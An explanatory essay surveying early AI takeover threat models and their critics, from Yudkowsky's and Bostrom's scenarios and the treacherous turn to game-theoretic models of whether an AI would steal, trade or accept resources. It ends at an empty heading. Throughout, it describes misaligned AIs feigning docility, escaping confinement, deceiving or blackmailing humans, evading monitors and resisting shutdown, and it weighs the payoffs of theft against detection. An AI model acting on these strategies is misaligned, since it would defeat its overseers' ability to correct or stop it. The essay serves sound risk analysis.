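# Would an AI Take Resources or Be Given Them? Early AI Takeover Scenarios and Their Critics

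## What was the early picture of an AI takeover?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, but in about 2000 a small group of writers began to turn it into a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. In their version, a single AI becomes far more intelligent than its makers, hides its goals, gets access to the internet, and collects money, computers and human helpers, largely by trickery or theft, until nobody can stop it. Most later writing on the subject starts from that story. Some defends it, and some objects that people may simply give an AI the things it supposedly has to take.

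Those things are resources in the broad sense of anything that helps an agent reach its goals. This includes money, computing power, equipment, access to systems, authority and human labour. A password or a person willing to sign for a parcel would also count.

### The people and their vocabulary

Two institutions produced much of this work. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI. The institute later turned to the dangers of such a system, and then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) centers its history of the period on these two men. The two best-known takeover scenarios are theirs. The scenarios are not independent,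 because Bostrom co-edited the volume in which Yudkowsky's appeared and then retold that scenario in his own book.

Both wrote about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Both assumed that it might be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers or users intend. A misaligned AI need not be hostile. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short overview from the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. They worried instead that an AI might have another use for the scarce resources, such as energy, that humans need to survive.

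The usual explanation of how a machine would get so far ahead of its makers came from the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at every such activity could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could do the same again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later writers took this condition very seriously.

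Burden and colleagues quote a passage from Yudkowsky's first years at the Singularity Institute. It describes a "default scenario" in which the first AI to improve itself past human level has, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. In this scenario, the AI's power comes directly from the speed of its self-improvement, and nobody gives it that power.

### Yudkowsky's version: one week and one helper

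Yudkowsky (2008) gave the first famous worked example of an AI takeover in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He drafted it in 2006 for the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Before telling the story, Yudkowsky had to explain why anyone should expect an AI to pull ahead suddenly, which he did with an analogy from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If each improvement an AI makes to itself similarly leads on average to *k* further improvements, the expected total from a single first improvement is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. In Yudkowsky's two examples, a *k* of 0.9994 yields about 1,700 improvements before the process dies out, while at 1.0006 the sum has no limit. Researchers could therefore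 make small advances at a steady pace, see steady results, and then cross a threshold after which the results are completely different. Nobody had measured *k* for any AI, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could not do a precise calculation, though he thought sharp jumps likely.

He then argued that a machine mind could also be very fast. Based on the physics of neurons, he thought it possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. Such a mind would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds, and a thousand years in about eight and a half hours.

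Yudkowsky argued that an AI would look for a way to act faster, in response to the natural objection that a fast thinker still has to wait for slow human hands. He compared its position to that of all of human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved at microns per second. People would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms. He thought an AI would do the same, and he offered one route it might take.

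The AI in this story starts with only great intelligence and a network connection. It solves a scientific problem, which lets it design molecules to do chosen jobs. It emails the designs to commercial laboratories that make molecules to order and ship them. It finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool with a cover story, and has that person receive the parcels and do some simple lab work. This produces crude molecular machinery that can take instructions. The AI uses it to build successively better machinery, until it has what Yudkowsky called rapid infrastructure, the means to act on the physical world at large scale and at its own pace. He guessed that the process might take about a week from the scientific breakthrough.

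In this scenario, deceit matters only in recruiting the helper, and the AI might be able to pay the helper instead. The laboratories are selling a service they advertise. Blackmail is the only coercion before the end, and there is hardly any force in the ordinary sense. Once the AI has its infrastructure, it doesn't need robot armies. It rearranges matter to suit its goals, and people die if those goals take no account of them.

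On a second reading, the strangest part is that the humans are all at work. Technicians fill orders, couriers deliver them, and somebody mixes the contents of some vials for a stranger. The AI's makers do not appear, and neither does anyone guarding it. The whole purchase would cost very little, and Yudkowsky does not explain where the money comes from. An AI in this position barely takes anything. It buys ordinary services at ordinary prices and conceals, or never mentions, what they are for.

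Yudkowsky presented the story as an example he had thought of, not as a forecast. He wrote that an AI would have over 19,000 years of thinking time in that one week and would presumably find something better. He compared the task to breaking into a computer system by combining several vulnerabilities, each too weak to be enough alone. If one path were blocked, the AI would pick another. A flaw in the biochemistry therefore doesn't refute the general claim, but the claim is also difficult to test, because no particular failure counts against it. Yudkowsky also warned in the same chapter that every detail added to a story lowers its probability while making it feel more convincing.

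In two brief passages of the chapter, people do give an AI something. In the first, a promising prototype attracts another $100 million of venture capital, which buys a thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky mentions this as one possible cause of a sudden jump in intelligence. He doubts that intelligence would rise by anything like a thousandfold, but he has little confidence in that doubt, and comparing human brains with chimpanzee brains suggests to him that small increases in hardware can support large improvements in software. In the second, he describes an "easy" situation, in which human institutions can reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give revocable power to the friendly ones. He prefers to plan for the hard situation, in which the first AI past some threshold determines the outcome and people have no choice in the matter.

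### Bostrom's version: four phases

Most readers first met the idea in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Its sixth chapter sets aside the question of motive and describes, in four phases, how a superintelligence that wanted to take control of the world could do so.

In the *pre-criticality* phase, scientists build what he calls a seed AI, a system able to improve its own intelligence. At first its programmers do most of the work, but the AI does more of it as it grows more capable. The humans supply everything, from the hardware to the labour, because building the system is their job, and the AI does not yet use deceit or force.

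The *recursive self-improvement* phase begins when the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. It then takes over the work of improving itself, and each improvement makes it better at making the next. This leads to an intelligence explosion, and by the end of the phase the system is strongly superintelligent.

Most of the deceit comes in the third phase, *covert preparation*. The AI works out a long-term plan. It may hide how intelligent it has become to avoid alarming people, and it may act docile and cooperative. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades the people guarding it to give it an internet connection, or it finds a technical way out. Once online, it can spread to more machines and raise money legally or illegally. To do physical work, it can hack into robots and automated laboratories and run them directly, persuade people to act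 for it, or pay for services. Throughout, the humans either believe that the AI is well behaved or don't know that they are dealing with an AI.

The AI first uses force in the last phase, *overt implementation*, when it is strong enough to drop the secrecy and humans can no longer affect the outcome. Bostrom suggests that this phase might begin with a "strike", in which the AI uses weapons it has invented and secretly put in place to eliminate humanity and any automatic systems that could oppose it. He also mentions slower methods, such as hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets or breaking into existing weapons, but thinks the AI might not need them. In another version, the AI doesn't attack at all. If it were sure that no one could interfere, it might simply cover the planet in power plants and computing facilities within days or weeks, and people would die as animals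 do when a forest is cleared for a car park.

The phases depend on six abilities, which Bostrom calls superpowers. He describes what each is for, and most are ways of getting resources.

| Superpower | What it would obtain | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | More intelligence, and through it any skill the AI lacks | Its own research |
| Strategizing | Nothing directly; a plan for reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition | Planning, with concealment where useful |
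| Social manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, decisions by states and organisations | Persuasion and deceit |
| Hacking | Computing power, stolen money, control of infrastructure and military robots | Break-ins and theft |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance systems, the means to settle space | Invention, and later force |
| Economic productivity | Wealth, and with it influence, services and hardware | Earning and buying |

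Bostrom's standard for these superpowers was very high. An AI has the superpower of economic productivity, for example, only if it substantially outperforms the rest of the global civilisation combined, and the same standard applies to technology research and intelligence amplification. He measured skill at manipulation or hacking against rivals, targets and security experts. At most one agent can therefore hold a given superpower at a time, and an AI could earn a good living or swindle a great many people without having any superpower in this sense.

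An AI need not start with all six. One that excels at intelligence amplification can teach itself the rest, and one that excels at strategizing could acquire them less directly. Bostrom gives an example that anticipates the later criticism, in which the AI might manoeuvre itself into becoming the system on which human programmers concentrate their efforts. The programmers would then be willingly providing a resource, their skilled labour.

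Human groups with a large advantage have often held back from seizing power. Bostrom argues that an AI would go through with it, partly because a single unified AI has no fellow conspirators to fear. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and perhaps twenty of those thirty-five to the other fifteen. Each member therefore has reason to fear the next round and keep to the existing rules. The argument assumes that there is only one AI and that it acts as one agent. If there were several AIs, or human accomplices who knew what they were part of, the conspirators would again have some reason to fear each other.

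Bostrom noted that an AI could use a growing number of technologies and might acquire them at digital speed. He listed cloud computing, drones, web-connected sensors, automated laboratories and factories, electronic payments, and software that helps people make decisions. But he doubted that they made a difference. The power of a superintelligence, he wrote, "resides in its brain, not its hands", and a single compliant accomplice would probably be enough to get it through the covert phase. He cited Yudkowsky's scenario as support, remarking that people find and persuade a gullible internet user every day.

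That remark explains much of the early picture. If intelligence can obtain everything else, it hardly matters whether people are generous or stingy with resources. Both writers thought the first step, from great intelligence to a foothold in the world, was the easy one.

### The treacherous turn

The covert phase depends on what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and begins to act against humans once it is strong enough to succeed. He wrote that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." Developers who saw their systems become more reliable with each version would reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer, and they would be wrong once the AI was strong enough to turn against them.

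The idea predates Bostrom. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a self-improving program fakes its own death so that it can keep growing unnoticed. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that unsafe AIs might pretend to be benevolent until they became powerful, because being destroyed would end their plans. Bostrom mostly added variations. An AI could let its makers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. It could even malfunction in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined the failure would trust the next model more.

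In another variation, the AI's good behavior is sincere at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, so that is how it behaves. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Only at that point might it start to deceive, by hiding this insight until it can act on it.

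Suppose that an aligned AI would pass a safety test 99 times in 100, and that a misaligned AI biding its time would pass 98 times in 100. A pass then multiplies the odds that the AI is aligned by 99/98, which barely changes them. A hundred passes would be better evidence if each were independent, but a consistent liar passes all of them for the same reason. This is a strong argument against relying on good behaviour alone, though it assumes that the AI becomes a competent liar before anyone catches it in a clumsy lie. An AI that improved slowly, under observation, would have to get through a stage in which it was inclined to deceive but not yet good at it. An intelligence explosion would make that stage very short, which is one reason the speed of the explosion matters so much to the takeover scenario.

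### Would more intelligence bring that much power?

*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book by the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, objected to an earlier assumption in this picture, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom began his chapter by observing that slightly better brains gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom also held that a superintelligence would stand to a person as a person stands to a mouse. Davis asked, "[W]hat if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Mice get along fine even though elephants have much bigger brains.

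He was not impressed by speed either, because a slower machine can do anything that one ten times as fast can do if its owner waits ten times as long. He also found it hard to believe that an AI could outwit eight billion people working together to avoid being enslaved or exterminated.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* is the most careful reply. It argues that Davis overstated Bostrom's position, since humans dominate chimpanzees without being omnipotent and an AI would need only the same kind of edge over humans. The gap between elephant and mouse is also a poor guide, according to MIRI, because it is weak evidence about what changes in hardware could do. The paper's main point is that the ability to save time is precisely the one to worry about. A community of AI scientists no cleverer than human ones but a million times faster could make about 115 years of intellectual progress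 in an hour, and 250,000 years' worth in three months. A person sent a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and equipment they wanted might well end up rich and powerful, and an AI with that much of a lead would be in a similar position relative to everyone now alive.

The reply successfully answers the claim that a machine could never gain a decisive advantage by thinking, but it is a weaker defence of the one-week takeover, as MIRI partly concedes in a note. If a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may limit an AI more than its thinking speed does, and would be easier for humans to monitor and regulate. The time traveller also brings equipment, not only knowledge. Experiments take time and construction takes physical work, however fast the AI thinks.

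Other resources exist only as long as people accept them. In the online reading group behind *Superintelligence 8*, a set of discussion notes from 2014 on Bostrom's chapter, one participant worried about an AI that traded its way to a large share of the world's wealth. Another answered, partly joking, that the world would close the stock markets before it put up with that, and that anyone wanting to buy shares afterwards would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. But an AI that depends on its bank balance does depend on other people agreeing to honour it. The same discussion also questioned Bostrom's starting point, suggesting that humans may have come to dominate because they pass knowledge on, and not because each of them is so clever. If so, intelligence alone would achieve less than he supposed, although an AI that could read everything humans have written would start with most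 of that knowledge.

The dispute is about how far intelligence can substitute for other resources. Yudkowsky and Bostrom believed that it could do so almost completely, so that an AI with a network connection and one pair of hands to work for it could get everything else it needed. If they were right, Davis's objection fails, and human caution about giving an AI money or machinery hardly matters. If an AI instead needs factories, capital, permissions and years of cooperation, a great deal depends on where it gets them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a later essay, traces much of the classic argument to this one assumption, that the AIs in question could take over the world very easily and by many different paths. If we relax that assumption, an AI deciding whether to try for power faces a much more complicated choice.

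Davis also advised that programs with great physical power, such as those that run the power grid, should be conventional software whose behaviour people understand very well, and that every machine should have an off switch it cannot block. He called this common sense. The advice assumes that people would keep the most capable systems away from the most important equipment, and he and the writers he was criticising largely agreed on that point.

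### The "classic takeover"

By 2016 the story was familiar enough that the researcher Kaj Sotala called it "the classic scenario." *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) used it as the starting point for a list of alternatives. Two years later, Sotala summarized it in one paragraph and labelled its parts so that readers could replace them with others. In this summary, a single AI gets its abilities from an intelligence explosion, escapes rather than being released, and waits to act until it has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Sotala also made explicit a premise that earlier authors had mostly left unstated, that the developers want to keep the AI strictly under control.

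*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes the "classic takeover", in which an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI and uses that ability to set off an intelligence explosion. It eventually escapes confinement and reaches the internet, where it secretly acquires influence and resources. Once it has enough of both, it strikes, ending humanity's time as a dominant player so that it can pursue its own plans.

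## Why would an AI take resources instead of trading for them?

Bostrom's four phases leave open why a superintelligence would want control of the world. The usual answer comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to collect resources. His argument does much more to explain why an AI would want resources than why it would take them, since an AI that wants a thousand computers could in principle rent them.

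### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. He argued that a rational agent acts as if it had a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and picks the actions with the highest average score. Most goals need physical and computational resources, and having more of them usually makes a better outcome possible. So the agent acquires resources as an instrumental goal, something it pursues because it helps with other goals.

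Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considered a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and its utility function includes no penalty for murder. The robot also needs computing power, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro concluded that this harmless-looking goal motivates breaking into computers and robbing banks. In a conference talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said such a machine would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

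The bank robbery is the weaker part of Omohundro's argument. A robot that plays superb chess could win prize money or give lessons. Omohundro lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways to get resources from others, with trade first. He showed that the robot would have no scruples about the other methods, but not that they would be easier or safer than trade. If the robot earns a good income from chess, it may have no reason to rob a guarded bank.

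He recognized that circumstances affect behavior. By the estimates he cited, sociopaths make up about 4% of people and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes, yet laws and enforcement usually keep sociopaths from doing harm. He wanted AI systems to have both cooperative goals and a legal structure similar to the one for humans.

In an early reply, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that whether an AI turns aggressive depends on whether it expects to do better by attacking than by cooperating, given the chance that the attack fails. If nobody can make AIs robustly safe, Shulman suggested, people might at least build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy. An AI that wants one good chess computer is much easier to satisfy than one that wants as many wins as possible.

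*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), by two researchers with ties to MIRI, is the most formal defence of Omohundro's argument. It models a universe divided into regions, with one agent whose available actions depend on the resources it holds. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where humans live. If it can get more resources out of that region than it spends there, and the surplus lets it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan includes taking the surplus. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

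Benson-Tilsen and Soares used their model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had said that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They replied that an agent with plenty of sunlight in the asteroid belt would still have reason to collect Earth's sunlight, unless collecting it uses more resources than it yields. They also answered J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who expected gains from trade to make intelligent machines behave ethically. In the model, an agent trades only as long as trade yields more than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought it reasonable to expect trade from an AI not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

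The theorems don't establish whether taking resources would involve less effort and risk for an AI than trading for them. They include no humans who can lock the door or call the police, and they assume an agent that can work out the best possible plan. Readers have to make their own assumptions about how difficult and risky force would be.

### Buying, stealing and receiving

Whether an AI would steal or trade depends on what it would gain or lose from each option and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI wants a block of computing time worth 100 to it, in units of whatever its goal is about. It can buy the block for 60. It can also steal the block, which uses up 10 in preparation and might be detected. If someone detects the theft, the AI loses the block and suffers a penalty of 200, perhaps because its owners shut it down for a while. A third possibility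 is that somebody gives it the block.

| Net gain to the AI (invented numbers) | 10% chance of detection | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stealing, on average | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Receiving a gift | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a 10% chance of detection, for example, stealing yields 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 60. If *V* is the value of the block, *B* its price, *C* the cost of preparing the theft, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, stealing beats buying when *B* > *C* + *p*(*V* + *F*). With these numbers, stealing and buying are equally good when the chance of detection is one in six.

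A more capable AI would presumably be harder to detect, which gives it a reason for a treacherous turn from trade to theft.

The penalty deters only an AI that has something to lose. If the AI expects its owners to delete it next week whatever it does, *F* is close to zero, and theft beats buying as long as the chance of detection is below 50%. If the AI has no money, or no legal way to spend it, it compares theft with getting nothing. With the penalty back at 200, theft is then the better choice as long as the chance of detection is below 30%. Forbidding an AI to buy things therefore makes theft more attractive, unless the rule also makes theft harder.

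A gift is better for the AI than trading or stealing because the AI doesn't have to pay, prepare a break-in, or worry about a victim looking for the thief. Only an AI that valued stealing for its own sake would steal a block of resources it could have for free. But real gifts are usually smaller than the recipient would like, and the giver may watch how the AI uses them or take them back. An AI that receives half a block still has to decide how to get the other half.

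### Would an AI dare to become powerful?

Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up using everything on Earth to make them. This example assumes that the AI is able to steal. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018), an economist at the University of Toronto, asked where that ability would come from.

Gans started from a "jungle" economy, a model in which nobody trades and the strong simply take from the weak. Humans range in strength from 0 to 1. The AI begins with no resources and a strength of 0, and it can raise its strength to *y* by spending *c*(*y*) on better ways to appropriate things. It can then take everything that belongs to people weaker than *y*. If a person of strength *s* holds *f*(*s*), the AI chooses *y* to maximise

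∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

The AI keeps gaining strength as long as the next strongest person holds more resources than the AI must use to become able to rob them. If this is true for everyone up to the strongest person, the AI takes everything. But each increase in strength must come from resources the AI has already taken, and since it starts with nothing, the first increase must require no resources. Gans remarked that philosophers usually get the AI past this point by having it persuade people or trade services with them. A gift of resources would also work.

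Nothing so far rules out the paperclip story. Gans then assumed that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gaining power. The paperclip AI would therefore have to build a second, stronger AI whose goal was power instead of paperclips. That AI would have good reason to take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the second AI on, because it prefers some paperclips to none. Under these assumptions the paperclip AI, like humans, faces the problem of controlling a stronger agent with different goals.

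The paperclip AI could still safely employ research AIs, because it could withhold resources from them. Gans concluded that such AIs would remain unable to seize resources, would get them only through voluntary trade, and could not make humans worse off.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about specialists. Gans defended it with the old economic case for the division of labour, but that case shows only that specialists are faster, while his proof needs them to be the only way for an AI to get better at appropriation. An AI that slowly improved at appropriation by itself would never have to trust another agent, and neither would one that could give its offspring exactly its own goals. Gans doubted that an AI would be much better than humans at writing a safe goal for a stronger agent, because a power-seeking AI could never be certain that its job was done and would keep accumulating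 power just in case. He said that his paper could not answer whether an AI could improve itself while keeping its original goals, and that if one could, the original danger would return. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both had in mind an AI that improves itself in this way.

The conclusion about voluntary trade is also too optimistic, because trade can harm people who are not part of it. An AI that honestly bought most of the electricity in a region would still raise the price for everyone else there.

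### Mutual attack, and a way out through contracts

In Gans's model, the humans only wait to see what the AI does. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein let the humans act too. In the paper, the AI is misaligned and strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control, but not strong enough to attack without risk. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

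| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two rational parties doing badly because neither can trust the other.

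Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can. Salib and Goldstein also rejected giving AIs only a right not to be deleted. People would gain by breaking that promise, so the AI would have little reason to believe it. Even a believable promise might not be enough. To make obedience worthwhile, people would have to leave the AI with more than 1,000 while keeping more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, that would be too little to cover both shares.

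They proposed giving AIs the rights that companies already have to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce smaller contracts against either side. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. In the model, each such exchange gives both parties a payoff of 3, while a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000. Because the exchanges can be repeated, each party's total passes 5,000 after 1,667 of them, which makes peace more valuable than war.

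Salib and Goldstein cited evidence from human conflicts that trade can reduce conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks in an experiment were more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, neither side could easily do without the other or get rid of it.

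One gap in the argument is that mutual attack remains stable even with contracts, because a party that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledged this and argued that the large rewards of trade would steer both sides towards peace.

They gave too little attention to impatience. They remarked in a note that if the parties valued later gains less than earlier ones, cooperation would generally just take more rounds to win, but it might never win. If each exchange counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000. To get above 5,000, each exchange has to count for more than 99.94% as much as the previous one, which is much easier if the parties trade every few minutes than if they trade once a year.

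The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, no matter when it attacks, so an AI that traded profitably for ten years and then attacked would apparently lose everything it had earned. A real AI might keep its earnings and spend them on the attack, which would be another example of the treacherous turn. Salib and Goldstein limited their claims to AIs of moderate power, and an AI that grows rich by trading may become more powerful than that.

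### Does paying stop the stealing?

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) applied the proposal to the paperclip maker. An AI of roughly human ability that stole to make paperclips would risk deactivation, which would reduce paperclip production. If it could legally own property and trade, it could buy or manufacture paperclips openly and would have less reason to hide its goal.

In a comment on Barnett's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared this to dealing with burglars by giving them the money so they don't have to sneak in at night. An AI will look for ways to break any law it would gain by breaking. Owning property would help an AI make more paperclips, but it could make even more if it could also secretly start a pandemic that benefited it. Byrnes imagined an AI that could double its wealth if its human business partners died, and that would kill them despite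 a 40% chance that someone would find out.

Barnett replied that people also want different things and mostly live in peace, because their institutions make crime a poor strategy. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who traced wars between rational parties to failed bargaining. Byrnes answered that people mostly keep the peace because they badly want to fit in, and an AI might not. A bargain with an AI that can start a pandemic is also extortion, and the AI could come back five minutes later and ask for much more.

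Byrnes is right that a gift doesn't reduce an unlimited appetite. In the invented example, an AI that has received one free block and values a second just as highly faces the same choice as before. But continuing gifts can change that choice. Suppose the AI expects five more free blocks and would lose them all if it were caught stealing. That adds 500 to the penalty, so stealing an extra block beats buying one only if the chance of detection is below about 6%, down from 17%. Barnett's case is therefore fairly good for AIs that people can still catch and punish. Byrnes's 40% is not absurd either, since a large enough prize makes almost any risk worth taking.

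Someone also has to be able to punish theft. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should have inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power it needs to exist. An AI whose survival was secure would then find a violent takeover inefficient. Such ownership would remove a motive for attack, but if it also ruled out shutdown, it would remove the most serious punishment for theft. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reports that some experts fear AI rights in general could rule out shutdown, but argues that the two are compatible and that a shutdown procedure could be at least as safe and feasible with AI rights as without them.

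### When nobody can punish the AI

None of this restrains the superintelligence of the early scenarios, which can evade any sanction. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argued that even such an AI might not take everything. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumed an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. Unlike Gans, he also assumed that the AI is strong enough to control any other AIs it employs.

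If governments can still punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than tolerating it, the AI buys its zinc at the market price. Thompson then removed people's defences from the scenario one at a time. In the first case, the AI is immune to punishment but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. If the AI takes everything people have, they move to a rival's area, and production moves with them. A farsighted AI therefore takes only as much as it can without driving people away.

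If there are no rivals, people can't leave, but they can still stop bothering to produce. The AI then does best as a kind of tax collector. Write *S* for what it gets by seizing everything now, *s* for the smaller amount it gets in each later period once people have lost the incentive to work, and *T* for what it gets from taxing them in every period. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. It taxes instead of plundering when

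δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With invented values of 100, 10 and 40, δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expected a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no stake in their future. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves the AI little to steal. If it wants zinc badly enough and can wait a little, it has to pay in advance. Thompson concluded that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

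Thompson's model gives a reason to doubt that an AI would cause human extinction, but hardly any reason to doubt that it would take over, since an AI that taxes a captive humanity forever has already done so. Thompson accepted that his reasoning extends to slavery, and observed that a patient owner would feed and educate its slaves and give them medical care if that raised their output.

The case against extinction also depends on people being worth keeping. Thompson appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that a party who is better at everything still gains by leaving some work to others. An AI might prefer to design spacecraft and let humans mine zinc. But comparative advantage concerns how to divide work among existing workers. It doesn't show that keeping humans is the best use of the land, food and energy they need. If the AI in the invented example could replace the miners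 with machines that bring in 50 per period, plundering would yield 100 at once and 50 in every later period, compared with 40 per period from taxing. The AI would then gain more by plundering, however patient it was. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had the same possibility in mind when they wrote of robotic laboratories spreading at the expense of the biosphere.

A weak AI that cares about the distant future can buy its zinc at the market price for years while it waits for the chance of detection to fall. Thompson's model leaves out this other effect of patience because his AI is at full strength from the start.

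## What precautions did the early picture assume?

Whether an AI does better by buying, stealing or waiting for gifts depends on how people treat it. In the standard takeover story, the people who matter are its developers, and they are careful. The story takes four things about them for granted:

1. They know that the AI may be dangerous.
2. They want it confined, which means cut off from the world except through a few guarded channels. Many writers call this boxing.
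3. They watch what it does.
4. They would shut it down if something alarmed them.

### How caution makes resources hard to get

Suppose again that an AI wants a block of computing time worth 100 to it. Developers who know that the AI may be dangerous will ask what the block is for before handing it over. A gift is the AI's best option, but it can get one only by convincing the developers that it is harmless, which requires deceiving them if it is misaligned.

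A confined AI has no bank account and no way to place an order, so it can't buy the resources. To steal them, it first has to find a flaw in the hardware or software around it, or persuade the gatekeeper, the person who decides whether to let it out. Either one adds to the work of preparing the theft.

Monitoring an AI raises the chance of detecting a theft of resources. If overseers read everything it writes, the AI has to hide its preparations or put off the theft until a treacherous turn.

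An AI loses more from being detected if the overseers respond by shutting it down. If they only took back the stolen block, an AI that couldn't buy would gain from stealing at any chance of detection below 90%, instead of the earlier 30%. Burden and colleagues, retelling Bostrom's paperclip example, find it understandable that overseers would try to shut the system down once they realised what it was doing. An AI that expects this has a reason to keep them from finding out, and to prevent the shutdown by force if they do.

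Changing the AI's goals so that it accepts the off switch is difficult. Burden and colleagues summarise work by Nate Soares and others on an AI that assigns a score to every outcome, including its own shutdown. The AI resists if it scores shutdown too low, and misbehaves to make its overseers switch it off if the score is too high. Even if the designers balance the scores so that the AI is indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever a risk turns out badly.

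As Sotala pointed out, an AI with developers like these has to collect what it needs either under constant supervision or on the run. While supervised, it has to deceive its developers, because asking openly would invite questions. If it is on the run, it has to steal, earn money under a false identity, or find accomplices who don't know what they are dealing with.

The assumptions also depend on one another. Developers who see no danger have little reason to confine the AI or watch it closely, and an off switch doesn't help much if nobody notices anything wrong. Sotala observed in 2016 that AI researchers used no confinement safeguards and that many of their systems were directly connected to the internet. He thought this reasonable because no system was anywhere near general intelligence, and he hoped researchers would add safeguards as their systems became more capable. The early picture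 therefore relies on developers noticing when the danger has arrived and changing their habits in time.

### The AI-box experiment

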